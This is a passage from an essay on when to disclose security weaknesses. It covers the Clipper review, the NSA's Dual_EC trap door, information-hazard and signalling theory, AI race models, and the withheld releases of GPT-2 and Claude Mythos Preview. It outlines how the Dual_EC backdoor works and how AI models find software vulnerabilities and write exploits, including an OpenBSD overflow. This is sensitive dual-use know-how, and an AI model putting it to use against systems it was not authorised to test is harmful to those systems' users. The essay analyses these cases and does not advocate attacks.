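Readers of the report in 1993 did not have that later check and had to judge the reviewers instead. Maher's employer was about to sell Clipper telephones, and he worked on them during the review. Sandia was a government laboratory. NSA staff helped program the tests, which ran on the agency's computer. None of this seems to have distorted the verdict, but critics could reasonably ask whether the six who had declined included people more hostile to the project.

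The reviewers' bigger handicap was that they could publish their conclusions but not most of their reasoning. Outsiders couldn't check the analysis for mistakes because the cipher was secret. Blaze was much less eminent than the panel, and his employer, AT&T, stood to lose sales from his discovery. Some AT&T executives could not understand why he would publish it, though his managers at Bell Labs defended him. But his credentials and motives hardly mattered, because he had explained every step and anyone with a card could repeat the experiment.

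The 1993 review lasted only five weeks, but the public analysts of 1998 learned a great deal in one. It helped that two groups were working at once and sharing ideas, and that everyone else could read the results. Adding people who were free to argue in public would probably have helped the 1993 review more than adding months.

The panel's limited review was still better than none for anyone who read it as a verdict on one component. Without it, the public would have had only the NSA's assurance. The reviewers ruled out some crude faults, such as keys that made the cipher easy to break, and said openly how much they had relied on the agency and how much they had left for later. They also warned against taking the review to mean that the whole Clipper system worked as advertised, and a customer who read it that way would have been misled.

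### A generator with a possible trap door

No outside panel reviewed the next secret. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and it usually uses a formula called a *pseudorandom number generator* to stretch a small amount of physical randomness into a long series of them. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict the numbers that follow, including secret keys.

The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC, around two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Its internal state is a secret number *s*. To produce output, the generator adds Q to itself *s* times and releases most of one coordinate of the result, *s*Q. To get its next state, it adds P to itself *s* times and takes a coordinate of *s*P. Computing *s* from *s*Q is impractically slow, so the output seems to reveal nothing about the state.

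But someone who knows a number *d* for which *d*Q equals P can reconstruct the point *s*Q from an output and multiply it by *d*. The result is *s*P, which gives her the next state. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, so she may have to try up to 65,536 candidates, which takes a computer very little time. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have arranged to know *d*, and nobody else could tell.

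In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q had come from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) prints Johnson's emailed reply. He wrote that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He added that Q could have been generated without a hidden private key, but the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. When a member of the standards group raised the danger in 2005, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

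NIST made Dual_EC one of four approved generators in June 2006. An appendix explained how users could make their own points, but a product had to use the NSA's points to get government certification. NIST also ignored a separate warning that the output was measurably biased. Releasing fewer bits at each step would have fixed the bias and, as it turned out, closed the trap door too, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary.

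### From warning to withdrawal

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented the problem at a cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they replaced Q with a point whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the number for the real points. Schneier (2007) publicized the warning more widely in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept the generator in the standard.

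Most cryptographers then assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC. On September 5, 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. The *New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC. More than 50 certified products included the generator, and it was the default in a software library from RSA Security. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

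NIST advised against using Dual_EC within days of the first reports. In April 2014 it dropped the algorithm from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST 2014).

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept the secret number, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The trap door would also have worked in practice. Bernstein and others put points whose secret number they knew into real software and attacked its secure web connections. A small group of computers recovered the generator's state in under three seconds for one version of RSA's library and in about an hour for another.

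### Doubts about everything else

In 2014 outside experts reviewed how this had happened. One of them, Edward Felten of Princeton, wrote that a trap door was "highly likely". His assessment was published with *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. When NIST approved the design, it had no elliptic-curve specialist and deferred to the NSA, which had many. NIST's approval therefore looked independent but added little to the NSA's own judgment.

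The NSA gave much the same assurances about Dual_EC as it had about DES, even though the unexplained S-boxes had made DES stronger and the unexplained points almost certainly made Dual_EC weaker. Such assurances are poor evidence of security if the agency would also give them for a standard it had sabotaged. Before 2013, a cryptographer could argue that the NSA would not risk its reputation that way, but afterwards that argument was very hard to make.

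The suspicion spread to standards with no known flaw. NIST recommended 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, and the NSA had generated some of them from starting values that it never explained. Felten pointed out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million starting values until one produced a weak curve. He had no evidence that it had done so, but NIST could not say how many values the NSA had tried.

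In 2015 Michael Wertheimer of the NSA called the agency's failure to drop Dual_EC "regrettable" and conceded that it "casts suspicion on the broader body of work" the NSA had done on standards, according to Threatpost's *NSA Official*. He expressed regret for the agency's support for the generator after the warnings, but not for the generator's design.

Felten thought NIST's original mistake was asking the wrong question. Its staff had considered whether they believed there was a trap door, when they should have considered whether to approve a generator that could have one. Felten believed that NIST could easily have held a public ceremony to choose new points at random. Like the mathematical methods for proving a withheld result, this would have given outsiders something they could check, so nobody would have needed to take the NSA's word about the points.

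## What theory says an announcement does

The people who fought over cryptography argued mostly from experience. Inman worried that foreign governments would replace ciphers the NSA could read, and Davida worried about foreign spies in American companies, but they had no common way to compare the two harms. In 1981, the year the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended voluntary review, economists studying warranties and salesmen published some theory that might have helped. The rest came later, from philosophy, military studies and game theory. This theory shows which facts the decision to announce depends on, but nobody has turned it into a rule for when to do so.

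### Ideas, attention and data

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories roughly match existence, location and method information.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without detailed instructions. Bostrom writes that merely showing that something like a nuclear bomb is possible can sometimes make someone else more likely to succeed in building one. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards an especially powerful idea, even one already in print. An adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, so a hint saves him work. A *data hazard* comes from the details themselves, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A laboratory that announces a weakness but withholds the attack removes only the data hazard.

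Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. That inference can be wrong, as it would have been if drawn from the Army's secrecy order on Shamir's identification scheme. Bostrom deliberately leaves false information out of his definition of information hazards, but a false claim to a capability can also change what rivals do.

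### When a rival starts to search

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to look for an attack on a cipher. It thinks the probability that an attack exists is *q*. If one does, the search will succeed with probability *s*, and success is worth *V*. The search costs *c*. A rival that cares only about its average gain will search if *q* × *s* × *V* is greater than *c*.

All the figures here are illustrative. Let *s* be 0.4, *V* 100 and *c* 10. A rival that puts *q* at 0.05 expects to gain 2 from a search that costs 10, so it does not search. If an announcement raises *q* to 0.9, the expected gain is 36 and the rival searches.

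The rival starts searching once *q* reaches 0.25, when it still thinks the claim is three times as likely to be false as true. An announcement can therefore start a search without convincing the rival. Raising *q* from 0.05 to 0.25 takes evidence that is only about six times as likely if the attack exists as if it doesn't, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.9 takes evidence that is 171 times as likely. Defenders also have a threshold for acting, which may be much higher if the repair is expensive. A vague claim could therefore prompt attackers to search before defenders see enough reason to make the repair.

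A location hint raises *s* or lowers *c*. If *q* is 0.2, the expected gain is 8 and the rival does not search. A hint that raises *s* to 0.6 increases the gain to 12, which is enough to make the rival search. Halving the cost of the search would have the same effect. But if the rival is nearly sure there is nothing to find, with *q* at 0.05, even certain success would be worth only 5, so a hint about where to look would not change its decision. With the DES tables, by contrast, *q* was high and *s* was low.

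Failed searches lower *q*, the rival's probability that there is something to find, which helps to explain why little effort goes into breaking well-studied ciphers. Suppose a rival starts with *q* at 0.5, and each search has a 40 per cent chance of success if there is something to find. After three failures, *q* should fall to about 0.18 and the rival should stop. A believable announcement raises *q* again, although the failures may also have taught the rival that its chance of success is lower than it thought. An announcement usually reaches many rivals at once. If five search independently, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent.

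### The exposed period

Let *M* be the number of years until defenders finish their repairs and *R* the number until attackers rediscover the weakness. The exposed period is then max(0, *M* − *R*) years, which is zero if the defenders finish first. These figures are illustrative too.

| Choice | Defenders finish (*M*) | Attackers rediscover (*R*) | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 9 years | 3 years | 6 years |
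| Announcement with a remedy ready | 1.5 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Announcement with no remedy ready | 8 years | 1 year | 7 years |

While attackers are ahead, an announcement helps if it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. Both announcements in the table save attackers two years. The first saves defenders seven and a half years, and the second saves them only one.

If attackers already have the method, *R* is zero and an announcement can't speed them up. Silence then leaves defenders exposed for nine years, and even the bad announcement in the last row cuts that to eight. The developer usually can't tell whether attackers have the method, and relying on an average rediscovery time can understate the exposure. Suppose attackers are equally likely to rediscover the weakness in one year or in 20. Defenders who need nine years then have a 50% chance of being exposed for eight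 years, so their expected exposure is four years. Using the average rediscovery time of 10.5 years would put it at zero.

The formula suits digital signatures better than encryption. Suppose defenders replace a system in 18 months and attackers break the old one after three years. The formula gives zero in both cases. This is right for signatures, because by then nobody will accept a new signature forged under the old scheme. But attackers who recorded encrypted traffic during those 18 months can read it once they break the old system.

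The history of cryptography suggests that *M* is hard to reduce. DES, Dual_EC and export-grade keys all stayed in use for years after public warnings. Browser makers moved much faster in 2015, when a few companies could fix the problem for everyone.

### Patches, locks and theorems

Shevlane and Dafoe examine what determines these times. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway or hear it from each other, and whether they could use it if it were published. Publication helps attackers most in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it. A leading intelligence service may be above that zone and an ordinary criminal below it. The zone also depends on what the researcher publishes, since working code helps people who couldn't use the theory alone.

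Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should disregard this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That makes sense for setting a norm, because if everyone relied on this defense, nobody would hold anything back. But a developer estimating *R* for a particular weakness can't ignore a competitor who is about to publish.

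Fields differ in how easily defenders can apply a remedy. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws are also common enough that attackers would probably find some anyway. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system on every door, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. For nuclear weapons, publication would help almost only attackers, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build better shelters.

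A mathematical attack on a cipher is somewhere between the software flaw and the lock. The weakness is in the design, so users have to move to another cipher at both ends of every connection, and some have the old one built into hardware. A new attack has also usually been much harder to discover than a software bug, so publishing it saves attackers more work. Both points favour withholding the method for a while. But a good replacement removes the weakness entirely, and designers who don't know an attack exists can't guard against it, as NTT learned with FEAL. AI may also be making attacks easier to discover, which would weaken the second reason for withholding. If a model can find attacks as quickly and cheaply as Claude found the one on HAWK, the difficulty of rediscovering an attack becomes closer to that of finding a bug.

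Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm more often than publishing software flaws, because many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. But Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields in general, and a model that finds software flaws produces the kind of knowledge that their framework treats as good for defence.

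### Claims that are also advertisements

All of this assumes that the audience at least partly believes the announcement. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it involves the same expense and risk for the speaker whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can work when both sides want the same thing, as when two people agree on where to meet. It works badly when the speaker gains from being believed, as an AI company does when it announces that its model can break codes.

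A *costly signal* is an action that is harder for a liar to take than for an honest speaker. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) mentions Michael Spence's account of higher education, in which talented workers get more schooling to show employers that they are talented. The signal fails if everyone finds the schooling equally easy.

Withholding a model is evidence of caution only if the model can do what the company says. If it can, withholding it is a costly signal because the company gives up sales, but a company that is lying about the capability has no such sales to give up. Readers therefore need separate evidence of the capability before they can credit the company with restraint. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Letting an outside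 examiner test the model and publish a negative verdict would be harder to fake. But it would also mean showing the examiner something dangerous, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency and security among the drawbacks of such signals.

If a company can prove its claim at little expense, economic theory gives a stronger result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and can't lie about the number, but may be vague. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst, the seller does best to state the exact number. Economists call this *unravelling*,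 because the seller with the fullest box gains by disclosing, then the seller with the next fullest, and so on down. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

By this reasoning, an announcement of "weaknesses" with no figure should mean that the weaknesses are too small to boast about. But both results assume that the speaker can prove the claim while losing little or nothing by doing so. A laboratory may be unable to prove an attack without giving it away, and even the size of the improvement might hint at where the weakness is. The laboratory therefore has an innocent reason to be vague, which a company with a trivial result can use as an excuse. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too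 vague to check. An unsupported claim to have a dangerous capability is more like the doctor's claim.

Unravelling still applies to whatever a laboratory could safely reveal. The laboratory could say who examined the result, how long they had and whether they were free to disagree in public, so readers can fairly count silence on those points against it. Readers need not all act on the announcement in the same way. An investor should assume the least impressive result that fits the announcement's wording, while an administrator who would lose far more from a real break than from replacing a cipher early may sensibly prepare for the worst.

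Grossman also considers sellers who can't prove quality. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built, but can tell when it breaks down, so a seller can offer a guarantee against breakdowns instead. A laboratory could similarly promise to publish its attack by a fixed date and to pay a large penalty if it missed the date.

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which news is good, and an announcement's several audiences may not. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers a firm that isn't sure what its audience prefers. Proof that a model is very good at hacking might attract customers but also regulators, so a laboratory may prefer to stay vague even if its result is strong.

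### Concealing or revealing a weapon

Before AI companies, armed forces had to decide whether to reveal their capabilities. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some capabilities depend on secrecy. In the 1960s, the United States could secretly track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans took years to recover part of this ability. A secret capability can't deter anyone, and an enemy may not believe a bare claim. A demonstration is more convincing, but it invites countermeasures.

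*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) suggests weighing how hard a capability would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. The United States allegedly kept an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING secret in the early 1980s because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited cheaply. In 1983 it revealed its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. Those intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive change. The paper concludes that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond.

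Under these criteria, an intelligence agency that breaks a cipher should hide the break, because its target can change ciphers. A laboratory that wants people to change ciphers should disclose a break for the same reason. This is essentially why Inman and the academics could agree about what publication would do and still disagree about whether it was good.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state need not choose between concealing and revealing. It can show that it can hit a ship at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. He also recalls a warning that Soviet warships looked invincible with their missiles and antennae on deck, while better American missiles were out of sight inside the hull. An impressive demonstration is therefore only a rough guide to strength.

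Armed forces can also use deception to avoid the trade-off. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about how. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can also provoke a competitor into spending money to counter a capability it only partly understands. An AI laboratory should not want to mislead others or provoke misdirected spending, because banks and hospitals would be among those repairing the wrong system.

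### Does knowing a rival's position make a race more dangerous?

An announcement may make competitors less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

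With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. When they are private, only weak teams take large risks, so a risky team wins only if both teams are weak, which is less likely. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first, safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI was, but laboratories that constantly test their own models are no longer in that position.

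The ranking can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little. If both enmity and *μ* are 0.5, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster with public capabilities and 78 per cent with private ones.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which is part of real research, to the earlier model, in which the higher score always wins. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as decisiveness grows without limit the results approach those of the earlier model. In the paper's main example enmity is high, at 0.9, and public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if decisiveness is above about 6. At 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time. When decisiveness is lower than about 6, luck matters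 enough that rivals who know they are level gain little by cutting corners, and those who know they are far apart compete less.

The two papers reach the same result for a decisive race between hostile rivals but disagree about how far it extends. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one. That seems to describe much current AI development, which makes the pessimistic result more relevant to announcements by laboratories that are close together in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states choose less safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears the risk of the other's carelessness. This assumption fits AI better than one in which only the winner runs a test, since every laboratory runs its own models.

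Neither model describes an announcement exactly. Both assume that the rivals have the same kind of information about each other and that it is correct, but a laboratory chooses what to reveal about its own position and might exaggerate it. One of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model is closer to an announcement. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. He did not back up the claim. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. When the United States learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

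## Two AI models withheld as dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. Unlike Khrushchev, who offered no evidence for his missiles, the company offered a good deal of evidence for what GPT-2 could do. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs in the same style, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

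OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the harms the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper, sample texts and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, calling the decision an experiment and acknowledging that it might be wrong. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss what such models would do.

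So OpenAI revealed that the capability existed and published much of the method, but withheld the finished tool. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of the company's previous model, with more than ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a rival needed data, computing power and patience more than a new idea.

### Nine months and four sizes

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. In May it adopted a staged release, and by November it had published all four sizes of the model.

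| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | What others could do by then, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many groups could train a model about as good as this one |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Others had released larger models |

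The scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, one of four outside institutions that studied the unreleased versions for OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the arrangement. In an early experiment, a person picked out some of the model's better news articles, and 72 per cent of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. The scores in the table come from a later experiment in which a script chose the articles, as it might in a mass disinformation campaign. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

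OpenAI treated the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the largest model. This argument is weak by itself, because a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can reach any level of danger through small increases.

The detection studies were less comforting. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. It would need to be that accurate because most text is genuine. If a machine wrote one post in a hundred, and the detector misjudged one post in twenty, it would flag about five genuine posts for every fake. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A simpler detector was right 88 per cent of the time about text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent about text from the largest, compared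 with 50 per cent for random guessing. Meanwhile, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda for each.

OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no working code and no misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. This is one of the few direct observations of an announcement attracting would-be attackers, an effect Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The people it attracted did not have the skills to do much. OpenAI could not watch governments in the same way, though it knew that several had experimented with the model.

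### Two students and $50,000

In August 2019 Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Renting the computing cost about $50,000, by their estimate. Their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they tried. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that large models were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text.

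Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, thought he had replicated GPT-2 first. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he said he would publish his copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he withheld it. Tests done with OpenAI's help also showed that his copy was much worse than the original. On one standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, his scored about 44 and OpenAI's about 19. Leahy admits in *Addendum* that he made beginner's mistakes in his earlier evaluation. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he lacked some details of its training setup.

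Those unpublished details therefore gave OpenAI some protection for about six months. Leahy's case also shows that someone can sincerely announce a capability they do not have. He discovered his mistake only because the people with the real model helped him check.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Others had already published larger models, so withholding this one was by then protecting very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

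### A stunt or a rehearsal

The critics accepted that GPT-2 was impressive. A former OpenAI intern recalls in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that in 2016 he searched through his own dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence, so a whole coherent story from GPT-2 shocked him. The dispute was about whether the model was dangerous. The EFF, which had built a machine to end a similar argument about DES, warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jeremy Howard, who made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), described a largely negative reaction from academics, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

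OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 got publicity. *OpenAI*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient that urged the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of stories about research that was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI itself had described the danger more tentatively than those stories did.

Withholding the model also made access unequal among researchers, since OpenAI's partners could study the full version for months while everyone else had only the small ones. The Brown team wrote to OpenAI's researchers several times to ask how they had tested GPT-2 and got no useful answer. Academics could build their own copy for $50,000, but most did not have the money.

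OpenAI's best defence was that researchers would need habits of caution before they had a truly dangerous model, and that little would be lost by practising on GPT-2. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that weighing misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research. Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. GROVER's developers released their model in stages, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models.

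But if the feared harm doesn't appear after a rehearsal, people remember a false alarm and discount the next warning. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, later concluded that such forecasts tend to be right about what will happen but poor at predicting when, how widely and how badly. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes this and adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

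### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who had all signed the GPT-2 announcement, later moved to Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its own withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose danger was easier to specify than GPT-2's.

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a program that uses one. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a mistake in a large body of code, while writing an exploit is the separate skill of turning a known mistake into control of the machine. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both skills.

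*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In one test, the models were given vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Another test ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and reuse, and graded the worst failure each model could cause. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically for these tasks, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its performance to general improvements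 in coding and reasoning.

They reported thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When data goes missing in transit, the receiving computer tells the sender which stretches have arrived, and a sender running OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked where each reported stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could give a starting point so far away that the arithmetic overflowed, making the number appear to be both below the gap and above everything received so far. The system would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new entry to the one it had just deleted, and crash.

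Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found this mistake cost under $50. Someone who already knew which file to examine might have needed only a few such runs, so a hint about the location could have saved nearly all of the money.

OpenBSD's developers fixed the bug before the announcement, so anyone could check this example. Readers could not check most of the others, because developers had not yet fixed over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found, and Anthropic described these only in general terms. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports so that people could verify them later. It also hired security professionals to review 198 reports by hand, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases.

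### Who could use it

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code.

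According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent and $125 for each million they received. Anthropic also promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days, and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

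The restriction was a costly signal in that Anthropic gave up some sales, but the company also gave many of the world's largest technology companies access to its best model and set a price for using it after the free credits ended. The warning may still have been sincere, but Anthropic gave up less than the phrase "withheld from the public" suggests.

### Testing the charge of exaggeration

Sceptics objected at once. One of them, whom Marcus quotes in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, without making clear how much people had helped it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had publicized the warning about Dual_EC in 2007, was blunter. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said it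 was untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did. Even Rob Wiblin, whose own video had helped to spread the alarm, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50 per cent in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

The UK government's AI Security Institute did get to test the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, the simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against strong defences.

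The fullest outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Epoch AI attributed some people's reports that the two models were level partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

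The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. After the launch, twenty-one organisations published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142 per cent above their 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free credits available. An older model might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if somebody had paid to use it for the search.

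The maintainers of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code when they tried Claude Mythos Preview. It reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, and if it had almost no vulnerabilities left, even a much better model would have found few.

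The other comes from a security company called AISLE, which claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. AISLE was working from published examples, so it knew that each vulnerability was real and which code contained it. A model given the right piece of code to judge has a much easier task than one that must find it among thousands of files, most of them harmless.

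This objection doesn't refute AISLE's argument, because Anthropic's own method was simpler than it may sound. It had Claude rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting mistakes, then had a separate copy of the model examine each one. Someone with a cheap model could do that too. The difficulty comes afterwards, because a model that reports too many false vulnerabilities makes the real ones hard to pick out. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities comes mostly from reducing this problem. It can write an exploit to confirm that a suspected vulnerability is real, so people waste less time on its reports.

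Schneier was therefore partly right about discovery. The rest of Anthropic's claim is well supported, and a large advance in writing exploits was enough by itself to justify some caution.

### Rivals, intruders and governments

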